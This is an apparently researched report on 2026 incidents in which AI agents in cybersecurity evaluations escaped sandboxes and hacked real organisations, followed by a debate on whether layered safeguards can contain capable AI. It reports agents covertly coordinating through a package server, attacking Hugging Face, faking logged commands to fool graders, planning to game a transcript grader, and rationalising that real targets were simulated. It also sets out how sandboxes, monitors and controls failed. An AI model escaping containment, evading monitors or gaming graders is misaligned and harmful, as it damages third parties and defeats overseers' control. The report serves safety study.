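Bad behaviour in a test is informative even if the model thinks that nothing in the test is real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model believed it was in a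 simulation. Good behaviour deserves less weight if the model recognised that it was being tested.

The laboratory can estimate how a model's behaviour changes when it knows it is being tested by running each test with and without a line announcing the test, and by comparing the results with logs of ordinary work. It can also rely more on layers that staff can test without a model's cooperation. For example, an engineer can check a cap on outgoing data by running a simple program that sends random bytes until the cap stops it.

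## How the layers failed in the incidents of 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a routine test of their hacking skills. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' maximum capability, so it ran them without the filters that block hacking requests in its products. It relied on isolation to stop the agents from doing damage.

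### What OpenAI had designed

In its technical report, OpenAI describes an environment in which every run had its own sandbox and no direct internet connection. One internal package server supplied software so that the sandboxes never had to contact public websites. Some other research projects could also fetch web pages through a controlled service. Most agents were supposed to work alone.

The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, and a research model of similar size that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The research model powered about 95% of the agents involved in the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR carried out with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research.

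### From a note in May to an outage in July

The problems began in training, two months before the break-in. On May 8, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using online documents that it could not open. It tried to reach them through the package server, failed, and accidentally left a file on the server. On May 12, another agent needed a missing file and left a note on the server asking any agent with a copy to upload it. The next day, other agents found such notes and started posting their own. The credential they all shared let them write to the server, so they did not have to break into anything.

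By May 26, agents had found a way to reach the internet through the server. Around that date an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access, but the tests and training continued.

Agents gained administrator rights on the server on June 26. The next day, a security tool flagged a scan of the research network for open connections. On-call staff traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other machines. They advised that the run did not need to stop, and the agents kept their administrator access for another week.

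The agents' traffic then overloaded the server, which went down late on July 4. While investigating the outage, staff found an unauthorised administrator account and took the server offline. Over July 5 and 6 they removed the shared credential from new work, blocked the flaw the agents had used, and built a new server, which erased the message board. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7.

### The break-in

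The new server kept the agents off the internet for less than two days. On July 8 they got out through a different flaw and set up new message boards, using folder names as messages. Erasing the old board had not removed what the research model had learned while training with that board in use. OpenAI found that the training had reinforced this kind of improvised cooperation.

Within three hours of the first post, the main board had 53 agents and 1,188 messages, by METR's count. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files. They were a small minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, but they organised themselves quickly. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed on parts of their work. Some agents risked ruining their own tasks to get results that would help the rest.

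On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed on the internet, and posted them on the board. Agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's systems early on July 11 and were running commands there by the afternoon. Within 13 hours of the first command, they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. They eventually ran code on 41 of the programs that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories.

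About 700 agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began, over 90% joined in, though some may have done so only briefly. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that wrote in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. A few agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

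None of OpenAI's safeguards is known to have ended the attack. At about 01:30 on July 12, many of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators. METR could not establish why, but thinks an unrelated process probably shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13.

### Four days before anyone made the connection

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

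Meanwhile, agents were still active inside OpenAI. On July 19, at 12:03 UTC, a security tool raised an alert about unusual use of the package server's accounts. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and took control of a research cluster. Those credentials might have let an agent interfere with the monitoring, although OpenAI does not report that any did.

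On July 20, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after its own break-in, and that its records contained the address of OpenAI's package server. OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21.

That announcement, OpenAI (2026), described a "highly isolated environment" and did not mention the message board or the warnings in May and June. Both became public in August. Anyone judging a developer by its first statement about an incident should expect the account to change.

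### Impossible tasks and an imaginary examiner

The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to come up there. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to join the board.

A task that no model has solved may still be solvable. But METR reports that ExploitGym's creators think 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the intended flaw. If that estimate is right, OpenAI's models must have obtained correct answers to at least 70 tasks that could not be solved as intended, so they got those answers in some other way.

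OpenAI's grader checked only the flag. Within hours of starting the main board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, so they could have passed by submitting it. They did not, because they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and believed that a grader would also read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the flag. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this grader worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's July statement had said the models were after the test's solutions.

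Either way, the attack gained them nothing. The lesson is to remove unsolvable tasks, or to let an agent report that a task is broken and get credit for stopping. OpenAI now says it trains its models to do this. It would not make an agent safe in other situations, but it removes a reason to search for a way out.

### What the outside investigators could and could not examine

Most of what is publicly known about the agents' behaviour and reasoning comes from OpenAI or from data that OpenAI chose to share. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. The original plan was two days and about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and provided about 1,300 transcripts in all. METR estimates that these cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity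 on the main board.

OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13, and nearly all the transcripts date from July 7 or later. This left out the first notes in May, the team that saw them, and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own network after July 13. The agreed questions also excluded how well the safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether OpenAI's planned repairs were adequate. The investigation is good evidence about what the agents did and why, but it does not check OpenAI's explanation of why its layers failed.

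OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and METR had to paraphrase the rest. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It also admits that its wish to avoid discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future influenced some of the wording.

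Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read them. These agents made errors that took some time to notice, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. METR saw no sign that the agents reading the transcripts lied, but is not confident that it would have caught them if they had.

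### Where each layer failed

The package server was the most serious weakness in the channels and the architecture. OpenAI had treated it as part of the barrier around the agents, but every sandbox could reach it, and it could reach the internet. The agents used it both to communicate with each other and to get out of their sandboxes, which made this a common-cause failure.

The shared credential made the first message board easy, but the second one did not depend on it. According to METR, the minimal permissions needed to install packages also let agents create folders. The product was not designed to hide one user's activity from another, and agents had noticed each other's downloads before they exchanged any messages. Removing the credential was still worthwhile, but OpenAI also needed a server that kept any trace of one agent's requests hidden from other agents.

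The logs were also less reliable than they looked. Agents learned to make a transcript show one command while the system ran another. METR found clear cases in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All were small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic grader. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately receive, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding. A laboratory should record an agent's commands somewhere the agent cannot reach, even after escaping its sandbox.

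OpenAI also ran these tests without its monitors that read models' reasoning, though it already used them on many training runs and on most of its staff's coding agents. A monitor that only alerts staff does not lower a model's score, so OpenAI could have kept the monitors on while the filters were off.

The institutional failure had two parts. In June, the staff on call knew about the message board and could have recommended stopping the run, but they had no clear rule that such behaviour was serious enough to justify doing so. In July, the leaders handling the outage treated the episode as a security breach in one server. OpenAI says they did not know about the message board or recognise the significance of the agents' communication. They might have waited longer before restarting if they had known what other staff had seen in May and June. OpenAI acknowledges that it should have responded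 sooner to some of the early signs, and its new escalation rules address both parts of the failure.

### Incidents at other developers

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On July 30, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations. All three happened in tests built by Irregular, an outside company that evaluates models' hacking skills. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

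In one incident, the fictional company that Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack shared its name with a real website. In four runs, the model attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these systems belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation but stopped when it identified the target as real.

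Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by then had noticed the break-in. Anthropic had not noticed either, because nobody was watching the tests as they ran. Its first search also missed some transcripts, and in August it found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, since the models appeared to believe that everything was simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models were also misaligned, in that they were reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. The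 research model's decision to stop now looks like luck, because it continued in most of the re-runs. Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate with other agents or hide evidence in any of the four incidents.

The same testing company was involved in incidents at three other developers:

- OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had attacked a real website whose name matched a fictional target, and had found and used credentials for the site.
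- Meta said one of its models had exploited a flaw in an outside service, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Irregular described the cause as the "exact same" fault that Anthropic had disclosed. Meta also confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026).
- Google confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May during a test run by Irregular, according to a news report quoted by Willison.

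A single supplier can therefore be a common cause of failure across an industry. Each developer might have thought its contractor's sandbox was a separate safeguard, but several were relying on the same sandbox.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a different problem, because it had deliberately given its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the limits of the test, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it.

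AISI's sandboxes held, and no agent tried to break out of them. The weak points were the open internet connection and the instructions, which did not specify how the agents could use it. In some runs, a mistake also made the task look impossible without breaking the rules, but agents misbehaved in some runs without that mistake too. AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

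AISI responded to its alert much faster than OpenAI did. The activity began on July 25, and general security monitoring detected unusual outgoing traffic on July 28. Staff had the authority to stop the runs, and within an hour they had stopped every one and isolated the machines. A monitor designed for the test might have caught the behaviour three days earlier.

The AISI tests also showed that agents can cooperate without an internal server. One agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents used accounts and files it had left behind. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view. Isolating one company's agents from each other would not close this channel as long as they can all read and write on the open internet.

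### Testing the missing safeguards afterwards

OpenAI and Anthropic both went back to check whether safeguards that were missing from these tests would have worked:

| Safeguard | Result of the later test |
|---|---|
| The instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products | Attacks on infrastructure in ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold |
| OpenAI's automatic review of risky actions | Would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked |
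| OpenAI's current reasoning monitors | Would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in |
| Anthropic's filters against hacking | Would have blocked its three main incidents |
| Anthropic's automatic review of risky actions | Would have blocked two of the three |
| Anthropic's new monitors that read reasoning after a run | Would have missed the Mythos 5 incident but caught the others |

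These results suggest that leaving the safeguards out made a large difference. However, OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and says the rate "can drop" a hundredfold, which describes a favourable result and not necessarily a typical one. OpenAI also created the test and improved its monitors after the incident, when it knew what to look for, so the results do not show how the safeguards would handle an unfamiliar attack.

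A hundredfold reduction might also have been too small. If it had applied evenly to the 700 agents in the attack, about seven would still have taken part. A single agent found the Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the rest. A test that counts how often individual agents misbehave can miss how one agent's success can change what all the others can do.

Tests on old transcripts also cannot show how agents would have reacted to being stopped. An agent whose action is blocked may try something else, and some of these agents had budgets that let them run for days. The published results also don't include how many harmless runs the monitors would have flagged. Too many false alarms could have led staff to stop reading the alerts by July.

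The claim about an earlier alert also assumes that staff would have acted on it. They received an alert on June 27, two weeks before the break-in, and let the run continue. A reasoning monitor might have shown them more clearly what the agents were planning, but OpenAI cannot determine by replaying transcripts whether they would then have stopped the run.

Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was taking place. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can repeat the model's mistakes. The laboratory should also have a check that does not depend on the model's explanation, such as an alarm that sounds whenever a sandbox reaches a public address.

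### Ordinary neglect or a new kind of opponent

Security specialists disagree about what these incidents mean. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, sees a failure of containment in which the outcome still depended on the security basics of the past three decades. A lot of evidence supports this view. OpenAI gave many agents one credential with more access than they needed, and let a run continue after an alert. Irregular left connections open that it thought were closed. Anthropic's models got into real companies' systems by exploiting weak passwords and using other well-known techniques, and Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have occurred if the tests had been isolated as intended.

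Others think the attackers matter more than the mistakes. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, calling the break-in "the first autonomous agent cyber attack" and "an unprecedented event". Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complains that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what it implied. (The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) OpenAI calls the break-in the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation, and warns that defenders can no longer assume a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction.

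Delangue's description of the OpenAI case as a "first" was reasonable when he wrote it, but Anthropic's records now show that single Claude agents had broken into real systems as early as January. The OpenAI case still differs in the number of agents and how they worked together. The agents shared discoveries across runs that were supposed to be separate and found several flaws that the package server's maker did not know about.

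The incidents in Irregular's tests fit the first explanation well. Getting through an open connection did not require a skilled attacker, and a short check would have revealed that the connection was open. Anthropic later found that its models were reckless, which explains why they misused the connection but not why it was there.

Neglect and the agents' capability are both needed to explain the Hugging Face case. Because of neglect, the agents had eight weeks to learn how to use the package server before the second board appeared. But better maintenance might only have delayed them, since OpenAI had removed the credential and fixed the known flaw by July 6, and they got out again on July 8. OpenAI also has an interest in stressing how capable its agents were, because its own mistakes look more forgivable against an unprecedented opponent. METR's independent count of the agents and their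 messages supports the claim about scale, but the investigators were not asked how well the safeguards should have worked.

Staff who find a flaw will make different decisions depending on whether they see it as a software fault or as the work of an opponent. Repairing the server and restarting the tests was a normal response to a software fault, but a poor one to an opponent that was still inside, because OpenAI put agents running on the same research model back into sandboxes that still shared a package server.

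## Arguments that layers will not hold against very capable AI

Agents needed less than two days to get through OpenAI's rebuilt package server. A better server would have held them for longer, but several critics doubt that such repairs will be enough against much more capable AI. Some of their arguments apply only to systems far more capable than today's, while others would apply even to a chemical plant with no AI in it. According to *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026), AI agents have already broken into other organisations' systems and out of their own. A full escape and the infiltration of an organisation by an AI insider are still hypothetical, though Sourbut thinks they may be close.

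### An opponent that searches for a way through

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are the best-known pessimists. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns that AI companies are trying to build systems smarter than humans at everything, and that life on Earth will end if they succeed. Their view implies an argument against relying on layers:

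1. Calculations about layers, like Reason's Swiss cheese model, treat it as bad luck when several layers fail at once.
2. An intelligent opponent does not depend on luck, because it can study the layers and choose an attack that all of them will miss.
3. An opponent much more intelligent than the designers will find attacks they never considered.
4. Layers therefore protect far less against such an opponent than the calculations suggest, and adding more of them hardly helps.

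The second premise is standard in computer security. Yudkowsky's Arbital page *AI safety mindset* compares designing a safe AI to defending a computer against people who will seek out any flaw. OscarD (2025), in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, adds that a sufficiently capable attacker may get past any number of weak layers with little extra effort. Adding more consumer firewalls and antivirus programs would not stop state hackers who knew of unpatched flaws, so one highly secure layer would be a better investment.

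How much the layers help depends on what the attacker learns from each failure. Suppose there are ten layers, and an attempt gets past each one 10% of the time. An attacker who has to pass all ten at once, without learning what went wrong, needs ten billion attempts on average. An attacker who can tell which layer stopped an attempt, and can reuse what worked on the earlier ones, needs only about 100, or ten per layer. OpenAI's agents were able to reuse what worked by sharing their discoveries on a message board.

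But those 100 attempts include about 90 failures, and each failure might alert somebody. If staff notice 5% of failed attempts and then shut the attacker out for good, the attacker has a 69% chance of passing any one layer but about a 2% chance of passing all ten. OscarD similarly argues that a layer unlikely to stop an attack can still delay it, reveal it and increase the resources it requires. This benefit almost disappears if the attacker rarely fails. With the same detection rate, an attacker with a 90% chance of passing each layer on the first try would defeat all ten about 95% of the time.

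A stronger reply is that some layers remove an ability entirely, so the opponent can't regain it by outwitting a safeguard. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, in a passage that Willison quotes, notes that no user, attacker or inventive model can steal credentials from a sandbox that never contained them. The opponent then has to attack whatever holds the credentials, or misuse them through the program that applies them on its behalf. These are fewer and simpler things to defend than a sandbox full of tools.

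Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, propose a "Fundamental Theorem of Security", which holds that every security system will eventually fail. They support it with a long list of picked locks, escapes from high-security prisons, hijacked aircraft and bribed officials. Such failures are tolerable in ordinary computer security, which aims only to reduce the number of successful attacks. But a single success by a superintelligent system might cause an irrecoverable catastrophe. Safety would then require that no attack ever succeeds, which they consider unachievable.

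The claim that every security system eventually fails is a generalisation from history, not a mathematical theorem, and it sets no deadline. If a system's chance of failing stays at 1% a year, it has a 37% chance of lasting a century. If that chance starts at 1% and halves every year, the system has about a 98% chance of never failing. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker advise anyone whose system has not failed to "just wait longer", so no record of success could count against their claim. Evidence could instead test the claim that defenders cannot reduce the risk faster than AI systems learn to exploit the weaknesses that remain.

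A weaker form of the argument already applies to today's AI. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a test in which GPT 5.6-Cyber broke out of virtual machines so often that the tester no longer thought an off-the-shelf one could contain a modern agent with hacking skills. Even a display gave the agent more to attack. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison also quotes, thinks that even an openly available model from 2025 could have managed an escape like OpenAI's with the right software around it. If he is right, that escape is better evidence that the sandbox was weak than that the model was unusually capable.

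The strong version of the argument, that no arrangement of layers would hold, assumes an AI that can beat the best human defenders and the AI systems helping them. No one has built such a system. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists three questions they leave open, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. Their argument would be weaker if several generations of models attacked the same well-built sandbox, with full knowledge of its design, and escaped no more often as they improved.

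Some people who accept the threat still favour layers. Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, argues that confinement is a poor solution by itself but can stop some treacherous AIs when combined with other measures. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that a hostile AI can break laws that defenders must obey, and that winning in a single area, such as cybersecurity or biology, might be enough for a takeover. It still concludes that layered defence is the most promising approach.

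### When one improvement weakens every layer

The strength of a sandbox, a monitor or a human reviewer depends on the agent it faces. If an AI becomes more capable in general, it may get better at finding software flaws, hiding its intentions and persuading people, all at the same time. The new capability is then a common cause that weakens all three layers, even though they seem very different. Dung and Mai include extreme or sudden progress among their shared failure conditions for this reason.

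Independent layers look effective because their failure rates multiply, but this also magnifies the effect when every layer gets worse. If a new model raises the miss rate of each of three independent layers fivefold, from 10% to 50%, their joint miss rate rises 125-fold, from 0.1% to 12.5%.

People are the layer that developers find hardest to upgrade. In his "AI-box" experiments, Yudkowsky played an imprisoned AI in a text conversation and tried to talk a volunteer into releasing it. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* notes that the volunteers sometimes refused, but too rarely to rely on. In the UK institute's test, an agent pressured a software maintainer, who also refused, but one refusal does not show how people would respond to a much more persuasive agent.

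Developers can respond with capability thresholds like the one behind OpenAI's pause over Astra. These thresholds keep the layers from falling behind only if tests detect the improvement before the model can use it against the laboratory, and managers then follow the rule. Defenders can also use the new model. For example, the imagined laboratory could have it search an offline copy of the sandboxes for flaws, then repair those flaws before giving the model any work that needs a network. A model trying to escape might omit some flaws from its report, so staff should compare its findings with those of other models and human testers.

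The argument depends on capability rising by more between one round of tests and the next than the layers can handle, but the AI need not be superhuman. *Hardening against AI takeover* argues that people who dismiss containment altogether are assuming a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a very short time. Defenders would then be like medieval knights facing nuclear weapons, but the essay considers such a takeoff far from guaranteed. Slower progress would give a laboratory time to notice that a monitor is missing more than it used to and to replace it.

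Layers that work equally well against each new model would be evidence against this argument. A cap on outgoing data is the best candidate, because a more capable agent cannot send more data through a connection than the hardware allows, though it can still try to persuade someone to raise the cap. Written reasoning, by contrast, is already becoming less useful to monitors. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that many in the AI safety community expect alignment to get harder as agents learn to reason covertly.

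### Matthew Green on whether sandboxes can contain agents

Green assesses the dispute between the same two camps in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, published on September 30, 2026. Security specialists think the AI laboratories only need better infrastructure, since the industry knows how to build sandboxes that work. Alignment researchers reply that no sandbox will hold a sufficiently intelligent agent, so developers must ensure that agents do not want to escape.

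Green sides with the security specialists on the events of 2026, arguing that the laboratories had contained their agents so badly that nobody can tell whether the models or the infrastructure was the real problem. When OpenAI rebuilt its package server in July, for instance, it did not fix an operating-system flaw that had been publicly known for weeks. *AI safety vs security* criticises two more of OpenAI's choices. The company blocked one common type of web request, apparently assuming that this would stop agents from writing anything to the internet. It also put a whole Microsoft cloud-storage domain on its list of approved addresses, and the agents got out through that domain.

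Green thinks fixing such mistakes would not be enough, because useful agents need information from outside. He compares a perfect sandbox to a prison with impregnable walls and an open front gate, through which visitors and packages pass all day. The walls still help by forcing all traffic through the gate, but security then depends on inspecting that traffic. Agents produce too much data for people to read, so another model has to inspect it. In practice, this "warden" will often be cheaper and less capable than the model it guards. A developer who cannot build a trustworthy model cannot build a trustworthy warden either, so Green regards the guarded sandbox as another version of the alignment problem.

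This conclusion is convincing for open-ended research but too strong for narrower work. If a warden only has to check whether an agent changed files outside one folder, ordinary software could do its job. Deciding whether a 3,000-line program contains a hidden attack takes good judgement and a lot of intelligence. Green's argument applies more as a task gives the agent more freedom.

Green worries most about agents that obey too readily. His example is Muse, Meta's personal agent, which works with its users' private data. Muse runs in a container and never receives their credentials. Outside the container, classifiers assess whether each action is safe, and a component with fixed rules makes the final decision. Green admires this design but still expects a worm to get through it one day. The defense depends on telling legitimate requests from planted ones, which he compares to the contest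 that spam filters and antivirus programs have been losing for thirty years. The agents in such an attack would stay inside their sandboxes and follow instructions from someone who had no right to give them.

Green concludes that sandboxes are necessary but only a very small part of the solution. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, distinguishes isolation, which determines whether an agent can reach a resource, from bounded authority, which determines what the agent may do there. Sandboxes tend to conflate the two. The group wants an agent's authority to shrink each time one agent delegates work to another. This would limit the damage from a worm, because a deceived agent could pass on only some of the authority it held.

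The worm needs no more capability than agents already have, but the warden problem gets worse as the prisoner becomes more capable relative to the warden. Cheap monitors that reliably caught attacks by much stronger models, without raising more false alarms than staff could handle, would be good evidence against Green's pessimism about wardens. His complaint about the laboratories would be out of date if one of them gave its security team authority over research and then went a year or two without an escape.

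### Safeguards that cause accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a different objection after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he concludes that a system that is both interactively complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later have a serious accident, however good its parts and staff are. A system is interactively complex if its parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. It is tightly coupled if problems spread too quickly for people to intervene. Safety devices are also parts of the system, so adding them creates more interactions.

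One of Perrow's examples is Fermi 1, a reactor near Monroe, Michigan. Safety advisers were concerned about what molten fuel would do if it collected at the bottom of the vessel, so late in the project the designers fitted zirconium plates there to help spread it out. In October 1966 one of these plates, installed to limit the consequences of a meltdown, came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, causing two fuel assemblies to partly melt.

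The political scientist Scott Sagan later identified three ways in which redundancy can backfire. A backup may interact with the rest of the system and cause a failure, as the plate did. People may do less because they assume somebody else is checking. An organisation may feel so well protected that it takes greater risks.

AI developers are already encountering these problems. Willison describes an attack on the automatic reviewer in Anthropic's coding tool. In a few runs, the agent noticed that it had started a malicious program and tried to stop it, but the reviewer that had allowed the program to start blocked the agent from shutting it down. Docker's *17,600 Actions* warns that asking people to approve every action eventually produces approval fatigue, though Docker sells container software and so has an interest in technical alternatives. Green quotes an engineer on OpenAI's agent security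 team who describes thousands of researchers who keep changing the environments they build for models, some of which include hundreds of tools. Any change can undermine the assumptions behind that environment's security.

Another layer can do more harm than good when the existing risk is already low. Suppose a laboratory has a 2% chance of a serious accident each year. A new safeguard would prevent half of these accidents but has a 0.3% chance of causing one itself. The total risk falls to about 1.3%, so the safeguard is worth having. If earlier layers had already reduced the risk to 0.2%, the same safeguard would raise it to about 0.4%. Owners should therefore examine a new safeguard more carefully when the system is already well protected.

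Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, gave the best-known reply to Perrow. They studied what they called high-reliability organisations, such as US Navy aircraft carriers, which run complex, fast-moving operations with very few accidents. On a carrier, the most junior sailor on deck can halt flight operations. Crews train constantly, treat small errors as warnings, and let the person who knows most take charge in a crisis, whatever their rank. On this view, complexity makes accidents likely only if the organisation is not good enough.

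Sagan tested the two theories against the history of US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found many more close calls than the optimistic theory would have predicted, and judged that the record fitted Perrow's theory better. AI laboratories also lack some of the carriers' advantages. A carrier's crew practises the same operation thousands of times, while a laboratory may change its model every few months. A very capable AI may also look for weaknesses in the laboratory's procedures, whereas the sea and the aircraft do not look for weaknesses in the crew's.

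Simplifying the system is therefore a safer response than relying on excellent staff. The laboratory can remove a tool that agents seldom use, or keep only the better of two overlapping monitors. Removing the package server's upload function closes a channel without adding anything that could fail.

This argument does not depend on advanced AI, since its first evidence came from reactors. More capable agents make it more serious because, as OscarD notes, an attacker can also exploit every interaction between layers. Developers could test the argument by recording what share of their incidents begin in a safeguard or because someone relied on one. If that share stayed small as they added layers, the added complexity would not be a reason to stop, though they would still have to manage it.

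### Competition and the slow loss of safeguards

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, explained in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997) why careful organisations become less careful without deciding to. Managers push staff to work cheaply, and staff look for ways to work with less effort. Both pressures move daily practice towards the point where accidents happen. Defence in depth makes this drift harder to notice, because breaking one safeguard usually has no visible effect while the others still work. Rasmussen therefore expected layers to decay systematically wherever cost pressure dominates.

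If safeguards reduce performance, and developers lose customers or staff when they fall behind, each developer has a reason to weaken its safeguards even if all would prefer that none did. Dung and Mai note that the higher this safety tax, the stronger the incentive to avoid it. *The perilous state of frontier AI* cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which found that leading laboratories consistently report results on capability tests but not on most safety tests.

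Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that it routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused outright a year earlier. It says better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, while the possible damage keeps growing with the model's abilities and access. It adds that not deploying agents now means giving up more than it used to.

When a developer loosens a restriction, it could be a sensible adjustment or the drift that Rasmussen predicted, and outsiders cannot tell which without figures. Expected damage is the chance of a failure multiplied by the damage it would do. If failures become ten times rarer but each does 100 times more damage, expected damage rises tenfold even though every safeguard has improved. The developer should therefore publish its estimates of both the chance of a failure and the damage it would do.

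One company's restraint does little to reduce the pressure on the others. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, estimates that removing any single company would slow AI development by less than 10%. Its staff would probably move to competitors, and the most safety-conscious laboratory would lose its influence over the others. He would prefer that companies state publicly that they will slow down if their rivals do. Soon after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, more than 1,000 employees of leading laboratories signed "Pacing The Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

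Rules that bind all competitors would remove the advantage of dropping a safeguard, but only if the expected penalty exceeds the saving. If a developer could save $1.6 million on a training run by switching off its monitoring, and inspectors caught one case in four, the penalty would have to exceed $6.4 million. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would be too low even if inspectors caught every case. National rules would also leave countries competing with each other. The journalist Shakeel Hashim, quoted by Alexander, explains that an agreement between the United States and China would need a way for each to check the other's training runs, and that companies are already working on the technology.

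Cheaper safeguards reduce the temptation to drop them. If a laboratory checks all of its agents' activity with a second model that costs as much to run as the agents, monitoring doubles the bill. If a simple detector that costs 1% as much as the agents checks everything first and passes only the most suspicious 5% to the second model, monitoring adds about 6%. The saving is worthwhile only if the detector misses few real attacks.

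Safeguards can drift at any level of AI capability, though the pressure to loosen them increases as AI becomes more valuable. Safeguards that stay in place through a commercially painful period are evidence against drift. OpenAI's decision to hold back its largest training run in August 2026 is one such case, but it came straight after an embarrassing break-in, when caution was easiest to defend. A better test will be whether the same rules remain in force, without added exceptions, after two quiet years.

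### Many layers and no strong one

A long list of safeguards can look reassuring even if each adds little protection. Chris Leong, commenting on OscarD's essay, observes that lining up six children in front of a tank won't stop it, even if someone calls this defence in depth. OscarD fears that researchers will avoid the hardest problem, making a superintelligent AI share its developers' aims, because it seems so difficult, and will build many minor defences instead. He also suggests that early in the Covid pandemic, masks, contact tracing and lockdowns may have been less cost-effective than faster testing and approval of vaccines.

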